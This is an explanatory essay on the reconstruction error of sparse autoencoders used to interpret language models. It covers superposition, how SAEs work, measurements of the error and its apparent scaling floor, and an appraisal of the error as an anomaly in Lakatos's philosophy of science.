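# Unexplained reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders as an anomaly for sparse dictionary learning

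## Sparse autoencoders and the part of an activation they leave out

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to approximate the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. They hope each direction stands for something a person can name, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence. The sum always leaves out part of the internal state, and researchers call this missing part the reconstruction error. Some of the error seems to persist as the list grows, and a language model predicts text less well when the sum replaces the original state. What the error means is an open question in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by working out what their parts compute. The error may be a flaw in current SAEs that better ones will reduce, or it may be a sign that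 the internal states of language models are not sums of this kind.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At every layer, each token has an *activation*, a vector that holds the results of the computation so far. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. This running sum is called the *residual stream*. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) write out the sum for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The activation after layer 20 is the activation after layer 19, plus the output of an attention block, which moves information between tokens, plus the output of an MLP block, which works on each token separately. Each of these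 vectors has 3,584 coordinates.

In an MLP layer, researchers call the individual coordinates of such a vector neurons. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but this seems to be rare in large language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called *polysemantic*. Individual coordinates of the residual stream are even less likely to be meaningful. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that no set of coordinates there is more meaningful than another, because one could transform them with an invertible linear map and undo the map in the weights that follow without changing what the model computes.

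Elhage and colleagues traced polysemantic neurons to *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. (A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, though Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and committed to none.) *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that when there are more features than neurons, the pigeonhole principle rules out giving each feature its own neuron. The network could instead give each feature a direction almost perpendicular to the others. A space of *d* dimensions holds only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *d*.

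Elhage and colleagues showed this in a tiny network trained to store five features in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other. In a regular pentagon, a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. The network can tolerate that noise or filter it out if features are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far the result carries over to full-sized language models.

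Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a two-dimensional space has two features at right angles to each other, with directions that lie diagonally between the neuron axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though there are no more features than dimensions. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives this as one of three ways it can happen; another is that the network represents features nonlinearly. An SAE is a tool for undoing superposition, so its usefulness depends on which explanation of polysemanticity is right.

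It also depends on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the claim that an activation is a sum of directions, each standing for one feature. If feature *i* has direction $d_i$ and is present with strength $f_i$, then

$$x = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + \dots$$

The features can be complicated functions of the text, as only the step from features to activation has to be linear. The best-known evidence for this linearity comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Linearity is also plausible in theory, because most of the arithmetic in a neural network is linear and a later layer can read a linearly stored feature in one step.

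Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic and a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, later conceded in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this formulation combines two claims. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional, and the second is that features behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. He thought the first claim could be dropped. A feature such as the day of the week might lie on a loop rather than a line, and most interpretability work would need little change. If features did not add and scale, he wrote, it would be "back to the drawing board". The distinction matters for the error because an SAE relies on both claims, and also on the assumption that only a few features are active on any one token.

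### How an SAE works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $x$ with $d$ coordinates and computes a strength for each of $n$ *latents*, the units of the SAE. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds up the results. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the basic version is

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

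$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

where $z$ lists the latents' strengths, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, the $W$s are learned matrices and the $b$s are learned offsets. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary: one direction per latent. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the squared length of the difference between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the active latents' strengths, weighted by the constant $\lambda$. The SAE is trained only on activations, without human labels or the language model's output.

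Sparse autoencoder designs differ mainly in how they keep most latents at zero. A ReLU with an L1 penalty zeroes negative values and penalizes positive ones in proportion to their size, which pushes weak latents to zero but also shrinks the strong ones. TopK keeps the *k* largest latents on each token and zeroes the rest, so it needs no L1 penalty. JumpReLU zeroes any latent below a positive threshold and leaves the others unchanged.

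The number of latents, called the *dictionary width*, usually far exceeds the number of coordinates. Bricken and colleagues decomposed the activity of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations. The average number of latents active on one token is the *L0*. Many of the SAEs that Engels and colleagues study have an L0 of about 60.

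### Measuring the error

The reconstruction error is the vector $x - \hat{x}$, the original activation minus the SAE's reconstruction of it. To compare errors across models and layers, researchers divide the mean squared length of the error by the total variance of the activations, which gives the *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU):

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert_2^2}$$

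Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens. An SAE that always returned the mean activation would score 1, and one that reconstructed every activation exactly would score 0. Some papers, including *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), instead report the fraction of variance explained, which is one minus this score.

Suppose, for example, that activations have three coordinates and a mean of zero, and one token has the activation (4, 3, 1). Its squared length is 16 + 9 + 1 = 26. A dictionary that captures only the first two coordinates reconstructs it as (4, 3, 0). The error is (0, 0, 1), which has a squared length of 1, so the unexplained share on this token is 1/26, or about 4%.

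An error this small can still change the model's output. Suppose the next layer computes five times the third coordinate minus two, and the model writes "not" if the result is positive and "now" otherwise. The result is 3 on the original activation, so the model writes "not", but −2 on the reconstruction, so it writes "now". Another dictionary that captures the first and third coordinates but misses the second would leave 9/26 of the squared length unexplained, about 35%, and the model would still write "not". FVU measures only the size of the error. To measure its effect, researchers usually run the model on the reconstruction and check how much its predictions worsen.

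In real models too, a small part of an activation can have a large effect on the output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split the vector for a concept into two parts. One part, built from directions to which the model's output is especially sensitive, held a median of 6 to 7% of the variance. When they swapped that part for the matching part of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder had this result in only 5%. The small part is not an SAE's error, and the difference is partly due to the experimenters choosing its directions for their influence on the output. Still, the experiment shows that such a small share of an activation's variance can account for most of an effect.

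High variance also doesn't guarantee that a direction matters to the model. In a study by Braun and colleagues that Shi and colleagues also describe, the direction with the most variance at one point in a model had no detectable function after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents to represent this direction, while an SAE whose training took the model's output into account used two.

### How much error to expect

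No one who proposed SAEs expected perfect reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues wrote their decomposition with an "approximately equal" sign, and the reasons are partly geometric. A TopK SAE limited to sixty active latents reconstructs each activation from directions that span at most sixty dimensions, while an activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584. A vector with no sparse structure would lie far from every sum of sixty dictionary directions, so a close reconstruction is already evidence of sparse structure in the model's activations. Even if the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly, this SAE will lose some features on a token where eighty are active, and it will miss any feature too rare for it to have learned a latent.

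The encoder also adds error. Recovering the exact set of active features from an activation is, in general, NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently, and an SAE's encoder uses only one matrix multiplication and a threshold. Bricken and colleagues chose this weak encoder partly because it is fast enough to run on billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the language model cannot access, because the model's own layers are about as simple as the encoder. On that view, a somewhat worse reconstruction may describe the model more faithfully.

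The error is easy to remove by letting more latents be active, but the resulting reconstruction explains nothing. In the three-coordinate example, suppose we add a latent for the third coordinate and allow all three to be active. The reconstruction of (4, 3, 1) is then 4 of the first direction, 3 of the second and 1 of the third. The error is zero, but the reconstruction only repeats the original coordinates. Gao and colleagues observe that reconstruction also becomes trivial at full scale when the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the effects of single latents on the output became less interpretable once 512 could be active at a time.

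Even an extremely sparse SAE can reconstruct everything if its dictionary is wide enough. Gao and colleagues imagine an infinitely wide SAE that uses only one latent per token. It could reconstruct perfectly because it could keep a separate latent for every possible activation. An FVU therefore means little without the SAE's width and L0. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off in weighting the sparsity penalty, where a higher weight makes the SAE lose information and a lower weight makes the latents harder to interpret.

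Even at moderate settings, an SAE can account for most of the variance with a dictionary that is almost entirely wrong. Korznikov and colleagues (included in the survey by Shi and colleagues) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs of exactly the right width and sparsity on them. Two common designs explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions. Those random directions lack the correlations that real features presumably have, so the result doesn't estimate how SAEs perform on language models. Still, a falling reconstruction error is weak evidence that the latents are the model's features.

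### The name "dark matter"

The error is often called "dark matter". Olah appears to have been the first to use the phrase for what SAEs miss, in a short note titled "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?" in the same July 2024 update from Anthropic, which presented its contents as preliminary thoughts. Olah was writing about features too rare for any SAE to find, not about reconstruction error.

Anthropic had recently extracted 13 million features from its language model Claude, some of which corresponded to neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city, and Olah estimated that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places. This suggested that Claude had at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE had found, with the missing ones correspondingly rarer in the training text. He compared dictionary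 learning to a telescope that had picked out the brightest stars and was beginning to resolve fainter ones, while most of the universe might stay out of reach. He used "dark matter" in its older astronomical sense, for matter that can't be observed directly but has observable effects, and he hoped the comparison would prompt researchers to study such features indirectly.

A few months later Engels and colleagues used "dark matter" to mean unexplained variance in activations, now its usual meaning, without citing Olah's note. The two meanings overlap only in part. A feature that occurs once in a billion tokens adds almost nothing to an average error, though many such features together might add a lot. An SAE's error can also contain things other than rare features, such as noise or the encoder's own mistakes. The older idea is now a hypothesis about what the error contains. *Resurrecting the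 Salmon*, for example, uses "dark matter" only for the part of the error that it attributes to linear features the SAE has not yet learned. By 2026 Shi and colleagues could list three measurements that go by the name: the share of activation variance that an SAE fails to reconstruct, the share of influence in a diagram of the model's computation that runs through unexplained terms, and the share of prompts, about a quarter in one study, for which researchers judged the resulting explanation satisfying. These shares have different denominators, so a percentage for one cannot be used as an estimate of another.

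## What counts as an anomaly and what counts as a refutation

Every SAE leaves some error, and the people who designed SAEs expected it to. The error can count against sparse dictionary learning, the practice of describing activations as weighted sums of a few learned directions, only if it is larger than the method's assumptions allow or different in kind. Even then, researchers could blame something else, such as a dictionary that is too small. Philosophers of science have long argued about when scientists may do this and when they should give up the theory. The most useful account for this case is in Imre Lakatos's essay "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes", published in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970).

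### Popper's rule and Kuhn's crises

Lakatos was trying to repair Karl Popper's view that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it, and that scientists should name such observations beforehand. If they then observe one, they should drop the theory and not rescue it with an assumption made up for the purpose. This rule is hard to reconcile with the history of science. Copernicus's theory implied that nearby stars should shift against distant ones as the Earth goes round the Sun. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), the shift is so small that nobody detected it until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published. By then astronomers had long taken the Earth's motion as established.

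The difficulty is partly logical. Newton's laws alone aren't enough to predict where a planet will be tonight. An astronomer also needs the masses and positions of the bodies involved, and has to assume that nothing else is pulling on the planet. If the planet turns up in the wrong place, at least one of the laws, the data or the assumption is wrong, but the observation doesn't show which. Lakatos illustrated this with an invented story. A planet strays from its predicted path, and a Newtonian physicist proposes that an unseen planet is pulling on it. Astronomers build a bigger telescope and find nothing, so he proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the second planet. A satellite finds no cloud, so he proposes that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. He never has to give up Newton's laws. Popper knew that no disproof is conclusive, so he proposed that scientists decide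 which background assumptions to treat as settled, and then attribute a failed prediction to the theory. Lakatos thought such decisions were reckless.

Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, argued that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", solving puzzles within a framework they share and don't question. When a puzzle goes unsolved, they blame the scientist working on it rather than the framework. Unsolved puzzles accumulate until the field loses confidence and enters a crisis, which ends when scientists adopt a new framework. Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher, has described his own field in Kuhn's terms. Lakatos agreed that scientists keep theories despite many failed predictions, and that they are often right to. But a crisis of confidence is a fact about scientists' psychology, and Lakatos wanted a standard for judging whether they had good reason to lose confidence.

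### Lakatos's standard

Lakatos judged *research programmes*, which are series of theories that share a *hard core* of assumptions their supporters have decided not to give up. The Newtonian hard core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. When a prediction fails, supporters change auxiliary assumptions instead, such as the number of planets. Lakatos called these auxiliary assumptions the *protective belt*, and he called the rule that protects the core the programme's *negative heuristic*.

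A programme also has a *positive heuristic*, a rough plan for what to work on next. Newton started with one point-like planet circling a fixed, point-like Sun. He then let both bodies move around their common centre of gravity, added more planets, replaced the points with balls, and eventually included the planets' pull on one another. He knew each early model was false and roughly knew what would replace it, so he learned little from a mismatch with the data. On this view, scientists with a good plan can reasonably leave an anomaly for later.

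Lakatos had a test for changes to the protective belt, so this does not excuse everything. A change is *progressive* if it predicts facts that nobody expected and some of those predictions come true. It is *degenerating* if it only accommodates known facts, or if its new predictions fail. Lakatos asked for confirmed predictions only "every now and then", because a programme may go through a long run of failures before a change succeeds. His colleague Elie Zahar later proposed that a known fact can also count as new if nobody designed the programme to explain it. This matters here because researchers already know that SAEs leave an error. An explanation of that error earns credit if someone devised the theory behind it for another purpose, or if it also predicts something about the error that no one has yet measured.

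In Lakatos's account of Popper's method, an anomaly is a result that conflicts with a theory combined with the assumption that no other factor is at work. Scientists can test that assumption by checking other possible factors one at a time. If factor after factor fails to explain the result, a follower of Popper will accept the assumption and treat the theory as refuted. But Lakatos held that "there is no falsification before the emergence of a better theory." The better theory has to explain what the old one got right and predict new facts, some of which are confirmed. A rival to sparse dictionary learning would therefore have to explain both why the error remains and why so many latents respond to something a person can name. It is unclear how strictly Lakatos meant this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he seemed to think people could reasonably give up Marxism,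 which he considered a degenerating programme, without a replacement.

The main objection to Lakatos came from Paul Feyerabend, in the same 1970 volume. Feyerabend argued that Lakatos's standard has no practical force without a time limit, since a programme that seems to be degenerating may be at the start of a longer advance. But any time limit is open to the complaint Lakatos had made against Popper, that if scientists may wait, they might as well wait a little longer. Lakatos replied that he was appraising programmes, not telling scientists what to work on, and that they could stay with a degenerating programme as long as they were honest about its record. Feyerabend thought this was barely different from "anything goes", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the problem as still open.

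Appraisals can also turn out wrong. In 1974 Peter Urbach, who worked closely with Lakatos, judged that the attempt to explain group differences in IQ by environment was degenerating. In 1987 James Flynn showed that people had scored far higher on IQ tests than their parents and grandparents, a difference that heredity could not explain. An appraisal of sparse dictionary learning by Lakatos's standard is similarly provisional.

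### Uranus, Mercury and chlorine

By the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus strayed from its calculated path. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the deviation. In September 1846, Johann Galle searched the position Le Verrier had sent him and found Neptune within one degree of it. Le Verrier and Adams had changed only an auxiliary assumption, the number of planets, and that change let astronomers predict where to find a planet no one knew existed.

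Mercury's orbit posed a similar problem. Its long axis rotates about 43 seconds of arc per century (roughly a hundredth of a degree) faster than Newton's theory predicts. Le Verrier reported the discrepancy in 1859, putting it at 38 seconds, and tried the remedy that had worked for Uranus. He proposed another planet, closer to the Sun, which came to be known as Vulcan. A few observers reported seeing it, but no one could confirm the sightings. In 1915 Einstein derived the 43 seconds from general relativity without another planet. Lakatos argued that only Einstein's explanation, and not the failure to find Vulcan, turned "a dull anomaly into a brilliant 'refutation'" of Newton's programme.

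Both discrepancies were small, persistent departures from a very successful theory, and the same man proposed the same kind of explanation for both. Nothing about them showed that one would end in a success for Newton's theory and the other in its replacement. The difference emerged only when astronomers looked for the planets. Similarly, the existence of an SAE error that researchers can't yet explain is weak evidence about its cause. Proposing a specific cause and checking for it is more informative.

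The third case took a century to resolve. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, taking hydrogen as 1. But chemists kept measuring chlorine at about 35.5. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples and considerably improved the methods of purification, but some values still weren't whole numbers. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas declared the theory "without foundations", while his colleague Marignac answered that the experimental methods might still be at fault. In 1886 William Crookes correctly suggested that some atomic weights were only averages, but the theories he built on this idea failed.

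Lakatos blames an assumption that both sides shared, that chemists can separate any two different pure elements by chemical means. Ernest Rutherford's school of physicists and chemists gave this up after 1910. Many elements come in several *isotopes*, which behave almost identically in chemical reactions but differ in weight. About three quarters of natural chlorine atoms have a weight very close to 35 and the rest are close to 37, so the average is about 0.75 × 35 + 0.25 × 37 = 35.5. Chemical purification would not have removed the extra half. Frederick Soddy, one of Rutherford's collaborators, compared the earlier chemists' careful measurements to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some more or less empty. An SAE's average error could also be a mixture of different things, in which case measuring it more precisely would not explain it.

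### A hard core for sparse dictionary learning

No one has agreed on an official hard core for sparse dictionary learning. Lakatos thought that programmes usually acquire theirs slowly, by trial and error. But three premises together would justify using SAEs to explain how a model works:

1. *Linearity*: a model's activations are mostly sparse sums of linear features.
2. *Recovery*: training an SAE for reconstruction and sparsity finds those features.
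3. *Use*: the model computes with those features.

The linearity premise is the linear representation hypothesis plus sparsity. An SAE could still fail on an activation that is a sum of feature directions if thousands of features were active on every token.

Recovery can fail even if linearity holds. Suppose a two-dimensional space holds three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and only one is ever active at a time. Anyone who knows this can identify the active feature from the direction of the activation. But a linear read-out, which is a weighted sum of the two coordinates, can't isolate the diagonal feature. Its value on (1, 1) is the sum of its values on (1, 0) and (0, 1), so if it is positive for the diagonal feature, it must also be positive for at least one of the others. A threshold doesn't solve this, because that other feature will exceed it when active strongly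 enough. An SAE could even reconstruct (1, 1) perfectly by using the other two features, neither of which is present.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) draws this distinction in general terms. A feature is linearly *represented* if it contributes a direction to the activation, and linearly *accessible* if a linear map can read it back out. A feature can be represented without being accessible, and SAEs rely on both properties because their encoders and decoders are built on linear maps.

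Researchers also can't easily check whether recovery has succeeded, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, work around this by choosing a specific task, building a dictionary using the concepts that matter for it, and comparing SAEs with that dictionary. This helps only where researchers already know which concepts to look for.

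The use premise concerns what the rest of the model does with the activation. A JPEG file stores a photograph efficiently as a sum of wave patterns, but that is not evidence that the scene was made of waves. An SAE's dictionary might likewise describe the activations efficiently but have little to do with how later layers process them.

### The strong and weak feature hypotheses

The linearity premise depends heavily on the word "mostly". In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), the interpretability researcher Lewis Smith separates two claims that people often conflate. The weak claim is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions in its activation space, and the strong claim is that all or the vast majority are. Smith considers the weak claim well supported and the strong one much more speculative. He adds that finding many linear features is not necessarily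 strong evidence that nearly all features are linear.

An SAE with ten thousand clear latents supports the weak claim, but the part of the activations it fails to reconstruct may or may not have the same form. The weak claim allows the error to contain almost anything, so no measurement of the error can refute it, whereas the strong claim implies something about the error and can therefore be refuted. A researcher who wants to find a few useful features in a model needs only the weak claim. Explaining all of a model's computation, or being confident that nothing important lies outside the dictionary, requires something close to the strong claim.

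Smith considers it a virtue of the strong claim that evidence could count against it. In a discussion under the post, *Aren't the MLPs in a transformer straightforward examples of this?*, he suggests that strong counter-evidence would be a structure that clearly does something in the model's computation but doesn't fit the description of a feature. His example is showing that some features need more than one dimension. He adds that a defender might restate such a finding in terms of one-dimensional features by "adding a lot of epicycles", or rescue the hypothesis by defining "feature" more vaguely. By Lakatos's test, allowing features with several dimensions, as Olah is willing to do, is progressive if it helps researchers predict where such features will turn up or what shape they will have, and degenerating if it only relabels whatever they find.

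Others doubted the strong hypothesis from the start. One commenter on the post expected it to be false and thought it wishful to hope that whatever is nonlinear in a network happens to be unimportant. Smith later added a note to the post, where he wrote that he thought his argument had been correct and had anticipated a move away from the strong hypothesis in thinking about SAEs.

Smith treats linearity and interpretability as logically independent assumptions. A model's activations could consist entirely of linear features that no human can name. A latent that nobody can interpret is therefore a practical problem for researchers, but not by itself evidence against linearity.

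### What the error should look like if the premises hold

None of the premises implies that an SAE of finite width will have zero error. They do imply something about how the error should behave. Suppose linearity holds apart from a little noise. Number the features from the largest contribution to the smallest. Let $p_i$ be the fraction of tokens on which feature $i$ is active, and $s_i$ its average squared strength on those tokens. If an SAE has learned the first $n$ features, and the feature directions are nearly perpendicular, its average squared error is roughly

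$$\sum_{i>n} p_i s_i + \sigma^2 + c$$

where the sum covers the features it has not learned, $\sigma^2$ is the noise, and $c$ comes from the SAE's own mistakes, such as activating the wrong latents.

If training keeps finding new features, the sum shrinks towards zero as the dictionary gets wider. *The error should therefore fall towards a small noise level as width grows*, provided the SAE's own mistakes are also small. But it may fall slowly. If the contributions $p_i s_i$ fall off as $1/i^2$, doubling the width roughly halves the sum. If they fall off as $1/i^{1.1}$, doubling the width removes only about 7% of it. Over the range of widths that are practical to train, this slow decline could look like a *floor*, a level the error approaches but never goes below.

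A real floor on reconstruction error, well above the noise, would count against the linearity premise because it would suggest that part of the activation is not a sparse sum of directions. But a defender could attribute the floor to a low L0, which makes an SAE miss some active features however wide its dictionary is, or to training that fails to use the extra latents.

A vanishing error would not prove linearity either. If a feature moves around a circle, an SAE could cover the circle with evenly spaced latents and use one at a time. With ten latents, the error would be at most about 10% of the squared length. With a hundred, it would be at most about 0.1%, even though the model has one circular feature rather than a hundred separate ones.

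The formula also implies that, if noise and mistakes are small, *most of the error should consist of rarer features that the SAE has not yet learned*. The error should then have the same kind of structure as the activation, so a wider dictionary could break much of it down into new latents, which should respond to less common things than the old ones. If the error consisted largely of something else, that would cast doubt on the recovery premise, and perhaps on linearity too.

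The obvious auxiliary assumption to blame is that the training penalty does no harm. The L1 penalty shrinks strong latents, so a common feature with a strength of 4 might come out as 3.5. The missing 0.5 lies along a direction already in the dictionary and has nothing to do with rare features. If this explanation is right, an SAE trained without the penalty should not leave that kind of error. If researchers train one and the error disappears, revising the assumption is progressive. If the error stays, they need another explanation.

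The premises imply less about how the error affects the model. If the model computes with the features and the SAE has missed only rare ones, then on most tokens the SAE has missed little that the model uses. *Leaving the error out should therefore barely harm the model's predictions, averaged over ordinary text*, and the harm should shrink as the dictionary grows. The prediction is limited to an average because a rare feature can matter a great deal on the few tokens where it appears. It also needs an extra assumption, that features which contribute little to the activation's variance usually contribute little to the output.

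If the model did much worse without the error, the natural response would be to doubt the use premise, since the model would seem to be computing with something outside the dictionary. A defender could answer that ordinary SAE training doesn't use the model's output, so the SAE may have missed small directions that the model needs. The defender could also argue that the experiment itself caused some of the drop in performance. The later layers were trained on the model's own activations. If a reconstruction is unlike any of those, some of the drop would come from that difference and not from a missing feature.

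## Whether the error disappears as the dictionary grows

If the premises of sparse dictionary learning hold, the error should fall towards a small noise level as the dictionary grows. Wider SAEs do leave less error if they are trained for long enough. The limit of this decline is much less certain, because researchers can only estimate it by fitting a curve to the widths they have trained and extrapolating. The fitted curves tend to level off with about a fifth to a quarter of the variance still unexplained.

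### The scaling law and its floor

In 2024 Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many widths on a GPT-4-series model, at one layer five sixths of the way through it. They trained each SAE until it stopped improving and measured its error on a scale equivalent to FVU. This error $L$ depended on the width $n$ and the number of active latents $k$ roughly as

$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k).$$

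The first term is a power law, so every doubling of the width multiplies it by the same factor, $2^{-\alpha}$. The second term, $B(k)$, is the floor, which doesn't depend on width. Gao and colleagues started with the power law alone and found that adding the floor substantially improved the fit.

For 50 active latents, their fitted constants give an exponent $\alpha$ of about 0.18 and a floor of about 0.19. At 16 million latents, the width of their largest SAE, the formula gives an error of about 0.27, and the floor makes up roughly 70% of it. Allowing more active latents makes the power-law term fall faster as the dictionary widens, but it only lowers the floor from about 0.20 at 32 active latents to about 0.18 at 128. If SAEs left a fifth of the variance unexplained because their L0 was too low, quadrupling the number of active latents should lower the floor by more than that.

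Gao and colleagues were at first unsure why the error should have a floor. They suggested that activations might contain structure other than sparse features or, in the extreme case, noise. Shi and colleagues describe the control experiment behind this suggestion, in which Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on random Gaussian vectors of the same dimension as GPT-2 small's activations. The error fell as a power of the number of latents, with an exponent of about 0.04 for the random vectors and 0.26 for the real activations. At those rates, halving the error takes more than 30 million times as many latents for the random vectors, compared with about 14 times as many for the real activations. Error from a noisy component would therefore look like a floor at any width researchers could train, even though it would keep falling slowly.

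If the error floor is noise that the model doesn't use, it does little to undermine the premises of sparse dictionary learning. But a fifth of the variance is a lot of noise, and a scaling law doesn't measure whether the model uses it.

### Why a floor is hard to detect

Suppose an SAE has an error of 0.40 and $\alpha$ is 0.25. Without a floor, the error halves each time the dictionary becomes 16 times as wide, so it falls to 0.20 at 16 times the original width and 0.10 at 256 times. With a floor of 0.10, only the 0.30 above the floor shrinks, so the error falls to 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 at 16 times the width and 0.10 + 0.075 = 0.175 at 256 times.

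These two curves look easy to tell apart, but only because the example fixes $\alpha$ in advance. Researchers have to estimate $\alpha$ from the same measurements, and a power law with no floor and a smaller exponent of about 0.17 also passes through 0.40 and 0.25:

| Width relative to the start | No floor, α = 0.25 | Floor of 0.10, α = 0.25 | No floor, α ≈ 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
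| 4 | 0.283 | 0.312 | 0.316 |
| 16 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 256 | 0.100 | 0.175 | 0.156 |
| 65,536 | 0.025 | 0.119 | 0.061 |

From the first width to 16 times that width, the last two columns differ by at most about 0.004, and at 256 times they differ by about 0.02. A researcher who started with 16,000 latents would need about 4 million to see a difference of 0.02, and about a billion to see one error twice as large as the other.

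Most published SAEs come in too few widths for this comparison. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) analysed 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's open collection for its Gemma 2 models, covering all 68 layers of two models. At most layers, the collection has only two widths, 16,000 latents and either 65,000 or 128,000. Errors measured at two widths are compatible with any floor below the smaller error. Zaher and colleagues could fit a floor at only six layers, where the collection has three to seven widths.

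Including the floor changed the rest of the fit considerably. Across three layers of the smaller model, the fitted exponent ranged from 0.12 to 0.23 without a floor and from 0.38 to 0.40 with one. Fitting the same SAEs without a floor therefore implies that extra latents help much less at some layers than at others, while including one implies that they help about equally and that the floors differ.

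Zaher and colleagues also tried other curves at these six layers, including a sum of two power laws, one falling quickly and the other slowly, which approaches zero as the dictionary grows. On a standard criterion that rewards closeness to the data and penalises extra parameters, the curve with a floor scored best at five of the six layers. This is some evidence that the error flattens over the widths in the collection. But a sufficiently slow power law is almost flat over those widths too, so the comparison can't rule out an error that keeps falling.

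Insufficient training can also flatten the curve. The training budgets in Gemma Scope grew more slowly than the widths, and the SAEs with 524,000 and a million latents were the furthest from convergence. At some settings a wider SAE had a larger error than a narrower one, which shouldn't happen with full training, since the wider SAE could leave its extra latents unused. Zaher and colleagues removed such points before fitting. But their filter keeps an undertrained SAE if its error is still lower than that of the next narrower one, and that SAE then bends the curve as a floor would.

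### Curves from Claude and Gemma

In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs of three widths on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Shi and colleagues, each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance. This shared minimum doesn't show how much the error fell from one width to the next. The widest SAE had 34 million latents, but Gao and colleagues point out that only 12 million were alive, meaning they still activated on some tokens. Plotting the error against the total number of latents would therefore make wide dictionaries look less effective than they are.

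Engels and colleagues give a full curve for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They took the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 60 active latents, in seven widths from 16,000 to about a million, and fitted

$$\mathrm{FVU} = 0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$$

where $W$ is the width. The formula gives 0.31 for the narrowest SAE and 0.22 for the widest, so at a million latents the floor already makes up about 85% of the error. Getting within 0.01 of the floor would take about 47 million latents. Roughly two thirds of the floor, 0.122, is error that Engels and colleagues could not predict with a linear map of the activation.

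A power law without a floor, drawn through the two ends of this curve, would run about 0.01 above it in the middle. This small bend is most of the evidence for a floor at this layer. Since these SAEs come from Gemma Scope, undertraining of the two widest could explain some of the bend. Engels and colleagues state that they extended the curve past a million latents by assuming the trend continues.

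Engels and colleagues' floor of 0.186 is close to the 0.19 that follows from Gao and colleagues' law for GPT-4, but this is probably a coincidence. The two groups studied different models at different relative depths, with different kinds of SAE and different choices of tokens. Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of each text because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily, whereas Gao and colleagues used texts only 64 tokens long. Zaher and colleagues discarded the tokens with the most extreme errors, because a few unusually large activations can distort an average.

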